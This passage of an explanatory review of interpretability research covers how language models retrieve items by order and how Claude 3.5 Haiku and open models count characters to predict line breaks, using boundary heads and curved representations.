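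To test whether induction heads caused the preference for the following token, Mistry and colleagues removed the heads with the highest induction scores, about 5% of the total. The preference disappeared. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, particularly in models trained on the larger datasets, which shows that the preference depends on the high-scoring heads in particular. However, their threshold for an induction head was low, since a head could qualify by giving just over 1% of its measured attention to the right tokens.

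Unlike Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patching, this ablation identifies heads that the behaviour depends on. But the task does not require the model to represent an item's place in the list, such as 250th, so the result does not show that induction heads retrieve items by order.

### Counting facts

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, isolated the order label in the question. He took the residual-stream vector at the end of a question about the first fact in a list, subtracted it from the vector for a question about the second, and averaged the difference over many lists. Adding this average to the vector for a question about the first fact of a new list should make the model answer with the second. Zhou repeated this for every pair of places in lists of four facts. The model gave the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B,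 while adding random vectors almost never produced that answer.

The label represents the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the vectors for questions about people like Carol were closer to the average for the second fact in at least 96% of cases.

In lists of up to eight facts, the labels for later places were closer together, and the edit worked less well for places whose labels were close to others. This spacing could explain the blur that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. Zhou concludes that models find facts by order and not by name, but most of the lists were short, and order works best in short lists.

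### Reliance on order varies between models

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the test with three competing answers to 22 models and 29 tasks. Order was the most common route in all 13 models that use the same rotary encoding in every layer. In the nine models that vary the encoding between layers, the matching word or the pointer was more common. Among answers that followed one of the three routes, order accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model, whose long-range layers rotate only the fastest quarter of pairs.

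These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same training settings. Limiting half of the layers to nearby tokens did not reduce reliance on order. Also removing rotary encoding from the remaining layers lowered the ratio of order-based answers to the other two kinds from 0.30 in the fully rotary model to 0.14. A classifier's accuracy at identifying an item's place from its vector fell from 94.8% to 82.7%, while its accuracy for the associated word stayed near 99%. This supports their explanation that layers limited to nearby tokens make it harder to build a consistent count across the whole list.

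Training data also affects whether a model finds an item by its order. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained only on text relied mainly on order, while models also trained on images matched content instead, even when tested on text.

Relying less on order can help or hurt, depending on the task. In Enouen and Galhotra's tests on long inputs, the model without long-range rotary encoding found 81% of the values when it had to return several for one key, while the fully rotary model found 35%. When it had to choose one of four keys that shared half their words, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 85% for the fully rotary model.

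## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its place in a line of text

A model's position encoding supplies neither an item's place in a list nor the number of characters since the last line break. Many emails, source files and scanned documents have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Neither quantity is in its input, because the model receives each token as an ID number, without its character count.

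In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, tracks its place in a line of text. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries so that no line exceeded a chosen width. The widths ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

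In the main example, the line width is 50 characters. The current line has reached 42 characters, and the likely next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight remain, so Haiku predicts a line break.

### The count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first approximated each of Haiku's activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called sparse features, from a learned set of ten million. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable. Ten of them tracked the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Features for higher counts covered wider ranges. At most counts two features were active, so their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either range alone.

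The researchers also averaged the residual stream in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features mark points along this curve. GPT-2's position vectors form a similar helix, but they come from a fixed table with one vector for each token position. Haiku has to compute its character count from the text.

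A curve that bends through a few dimensions separates neighbouring counts while keeping their vectors at similar lengths. Giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would take only one, but then either neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish or the vectors for high counts would be very long. The curve is still imprecise, since classifiers that predicted the count after the second layer had a typical error of five characters.

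### Boundary heads

Haiku represents the width of the text at newline tokens, using another family of features that respond to the length of the line that just ended. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the count so far in the current line. The query comes from the current token and reflects the count, and the key comes from the previous newline and reflects the width.

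A circle shows how the comparison works. Put count i at the angle iθ and width k at the angle kθ, and suppose that the head's query and key weights turn the count forward by ε steps. The score is then proportional to

cos((i + ε − k)θ)

This score is highest when k − i = ε, which means ε characters remain on the line. The same weights work for every width because the score depends only on the difference between k and i. Gemma 7B's previous-token head has a score of the same form, but its query and key are rotated by rotary encoding according to their token positions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the head's own weights perform the rotation, using a character count that earlier heads have computed.

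The method needs at least two dimensions. If count and width were points on a straight line, the head could only rescale them, and the score would be a multiple of i × k, which does not peak at any particular distance from the boundary.

To check whether Haiku's heads work this way, the researchers trained one set of classifiers to recognise each count and another to recognise each width, then compared the classifiers' weight vectors. Gurnee and colleagues report in the January 2026 version of their study that a count's vector was most similar to that of the equal width, but the cosine similarity reached only about 0.25. When they multiplied the vectors by a boundary head's query and key weights, the highest similarity was close to 1 and occurred at widths slightly greater than the count. When they used a random head from the same layer, the two sets of vectors showed almost no relationship.

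### Why one boundary head is not enough

Suppose that each character turns the circle by 15 degrees, and that two heads have offsets of 4 and 8 characters. Their scores are:

| Characters remaining | Head with offset 4 | Head with offset 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The first head has the same score with no characters left as with eight, but the second head's scores for these two counts are far apart. The second head also helps distinguish nearby counts around the first head's peak, where a cosine is almost flat. Between four and five remaining characters, the first head's score changes by only 0.03, while the second's changes by 0.21.

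Haiku has the same difficulty, since one of its boundary heads produces similar outputs when 5 characters remain in the line and when 17 remain. Gurnee and colleagues found two more heads in the same layer with different offsets. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but the sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, along which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. Other layers contain similar sets, usually of about three heads.

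Haiku's curve for the character count has more dimensions than a circle, which makes the comparison sharper. In the example, adding two circles that turn twice and three times as fast would fill six dimensions. The average score one character away from the peak would be 0.85, compared with 0.97 for the single circle. It would fall to −0.44 at five characters and return to about 0 at eight. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rebound, which they call ringing, throughout Haiku's representations of counts. They attribute it to fitting many distinct points into a few dimensions. The softmax limits the harm from the smaller peaks.

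Circles also explain how a single matrix can shift every count by the same amount, since it only has to rotate each circle by a suitable angle. No matrix can do this for an arbitrary curve. Haiku's curve is close to a combination of circles, which account for at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of best-fitting directions.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate tokens that fit on the line from those that don't. Such a boundary, fitted to averaged activations, ranked a real line break above a non-break 91% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues do not explain how the model handles next words that span several tokens, or several plausible next words with different lengths.

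### How many heads build the count

The count itself comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers, which affect it about four times as much as the MLPs do. Each of the important first-layer heads makes a rough estimate:

1. For the first s tokens of a line, the head attends to the previous newline. Tokens average about four characters, so its output points towards a count of about 4s.
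2. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of r.
3. When the newline no longer receives any attention, at least s + r tokens have passed, and the output points towards a count of about 4(s + r).
4. The output also shifts up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

For example, with s = 4 and r = 8, the estimate would move from about 16 to about 48 characters. The newline gives these heads a reference point, as the start token does in models without position encoding.

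The output of a single first-layer head moves along a nearly straight line. The heads have different values of s and r, so their outputs change at different places in the text line, and their sum bends into a curve. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Second-layer heads refine this estimate, and eleven heads from both layers together reach 0.97.

Haiku seems to compute the line width in a similar way, using a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how it combines the lengths of earlier lines, such as whether it takes the longest or averages the most recent.

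### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers set the part of the residual stream in the count's subspace to zero in one early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces of the same size.

The researchers also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. In three early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count, at the last token and the one before it. Editing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Editing the two-dimensional representation of how many characters remained also changed the prediction.

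These edits show that Haiku uses information in the two subspaces to place line breaks. They do not isolate the boundary heads, whose role the researchers inferred from the heads' weights, attention and outputs. The replacement results also come from a single prompt.

Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point. Another test inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line length. This drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the model's prediction of the line break.

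Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately from 0.79. A few, mostly strings associated with code such as ">>" and "||", lowered it much more. The strings that diverted more attention from the counting heads' usual targets tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports the proposed mechanism, but a code symbol could also make a line break less likely by suggesting that the text is no longer ordinary prose.

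### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The researchers had first looked for the mechanism using only classifiers and patching, and made little progress. They were testing for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found the boundary heads using query–key attribution, a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025).

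The method writes the residual-stream vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features:

x_i = Σ_a α_a f_a + r_i

x_j = Σ_b β_b f_b + r_j

Here f_a and f_b are feature vectors, α_a and β_b are their strengths, and r_i and r_j contain a constant and whatever the features fail to capture. With M = W_Qᵀ W_K, the score before division by √d is

x_iᵀ M x_j = Σ_a Σ_b α_a β_b (f_aᵀ M f_b) + terms containing r_i or r_j

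Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature. If their strengths are 2 and 3 and f_aᵀ M f_b is 1.5, the pair adds 9 to the score. The four-term expansion for GPT-2's first layer works the same way, but with only a token part and a position part on each side. Sparse features extend this kind of expansion to later layers.

In the line-breaking case, the strongest key feature indicated the previous line had 40–60 characters, and the strongest query feature indicated the current count was 35–50. Several neighbouring features were often active at once, which suggested they marked points on a continuous curve.

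Kamath and colleagues also tested the method on an induction prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". For some heads, attention to "Sally" depended partly on features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the keys of roughly 3–10% of Haiku's heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts.

The attributions can give an incomplete picture of a positional head. In the same prompt, a group of heads carries information about "Aunt" to the next token, "Sally". Their scores seemed to come mostly from a match between first names and titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". But if the text contained several people with titles, the heads would also need position to choose the right one. Kamath and colleagues left that question open. With rotary encoding, M also depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the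 formula needs to be extended.

The method explains a score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the competing tokens. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address this with a related method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They split each score into contributions from earlier components and remove the most important ones, recalculating the full softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Their method also handles rotary encoding. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits it found for identifying an indirect object had an average of 87 components, compared with 688 for an earlier method that approximated the softmax. Only 31% of the contributions it found in Gemma passed a test of whether a short description fitted them, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small.

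### A head with several functions

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a wide range of texts. One of the heads they examined in Haiku was a line-width head from the earlier study. It attends from a newline to the previous newline, but it also does two other things:

- It joins the parts of split words. Haiku's tokenizer divides "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
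- It joins the parts of split years. The tokenizer divides 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

These three behaviours account for most of the examples Luger and colleagues saw. In text without line breaks, a researcher could mistake the head for a previous-token head that works only on certain tokens.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. This alone is modest evidence for separate functions, because newlines, word endings and digits are already different inputs. Luger and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which they have not yet done. It would involve building three simpler heads that each perform one function and checking whether together they reproduce the original head.

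The examples of split years suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The cut-off had not appeared in the attention maps or the query–key attributions, and its cause is unknown.

A narrow task can also make a head's function look more specific than it is. Another head in Haiku attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. Its queries and keys form one continuous cloud, which does not settle whether it has one function or several. However, features that mark the relevant content in different kinds of text are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, and the head's key weights map them to similar vectors. Mainly for this reason, Luger and colleagues tentatively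 conclude that the head has a single broad function.

A third head did well on a test, but many of its strongest examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit the pattern tested. The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, with one city wrongly included. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other cities.

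### Counting in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Haiku's weights, so attempts to replicate the findings use other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. For some of the models, the table gives the share of line breaks each predicted correctly and the layer where a linear probe best recovered the character count.

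| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |

The largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the smaller Pythia 410M, which T-Tech attributes to differences in training data. The two Pythia models have almost equal probe scores but very different accuracy, so a count that a probe can read is not enough for good line breaking.

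Like Haiku, most of these models represent the count on a smooth curve, but three dimensions capture about as much variance as six do in Haiku. The count was not clearest in the first two layers of any of these models, whereas a linear probe after Haiku's second layer already had an R² of 0.985.

Part of the disagreement may come from the data. If every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is about 150 minus the number so far. A probe trained to find the count so far could pick up the characters remaining instead, which Haiku computes later in the network. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, which separates the two quantities.

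T-Tech's evidence is correlational. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found a helix in three dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B, and they tested its causal role. Removing these dimensions from the fifth layer sharply increased the error in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little effect.

They then trained the model to make the helix more regular, without training it on line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but copying the improved helix into the original model reduced it only to 12.9. Training directly on line breaks reduced the error most, to 4.6, but barely changed the helix. The model evidently uses the helix, but most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere.

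In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) describe the closest match to Haiku's boundary heads. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and found three heads in one layer whose combined output grows as the sentence nears its end. One head responds most strongly early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third near the end. All three share key weights, so their different ranges must come from their queries.

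The same heads respond when the model has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and let it predict where a third should end. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model usually predicted an end close to the shorter length. In two of the three heads, a query matched a key best when the current position was about equal to the target length, while the third head's match was skewed. The queries and keys lie on similar curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

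This is good evidence that the comparison is not specific to Haiku or to line breaks. However, the replacement changed everything at the closing marks. The researchers also identified the three heads by the size of their outputs, without removing the heads to test whether the model depends on them.

Other ordered quantities fit the pattern less well. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. The models represented bracket nesting depth and table column mostly along one dimension and indentation along two or three, while their representations of number size followed no clear order.

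To find heads that transform these representations, Bassi and Tomar measured how much a head's query weights change the relative distances between points. In Qwen3 4B, the highest value for indentation was 0.80, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Boundary heads rotate the representations, and a pure rotation would score zero because it preserves all distances, so a low value does not rule out Haiku's mechanism. Bassi and Tomar tested whether classifiers could recover each quantity, but not whether the models used it.

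### How the curve forms in training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text. The model improved abruptly at about the time the counting curve appeared. Early in training, removing the count's subspace had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing it increasingly raised the loss and suppressed line-break predictions. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone that the model came to rely on the curve.

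During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction. Both are typical of training that is escaping from a saddle point, where it had been stuck because the gradient almost vanishes. Starting from smaller random weights delayed the transition.

Every line in this experiment had the same width, so the model could learn one fixed limit without comparing its count with the length of an earlier line. The experiment therefore shows how a counting curve can form, but not how boundary heads develop.
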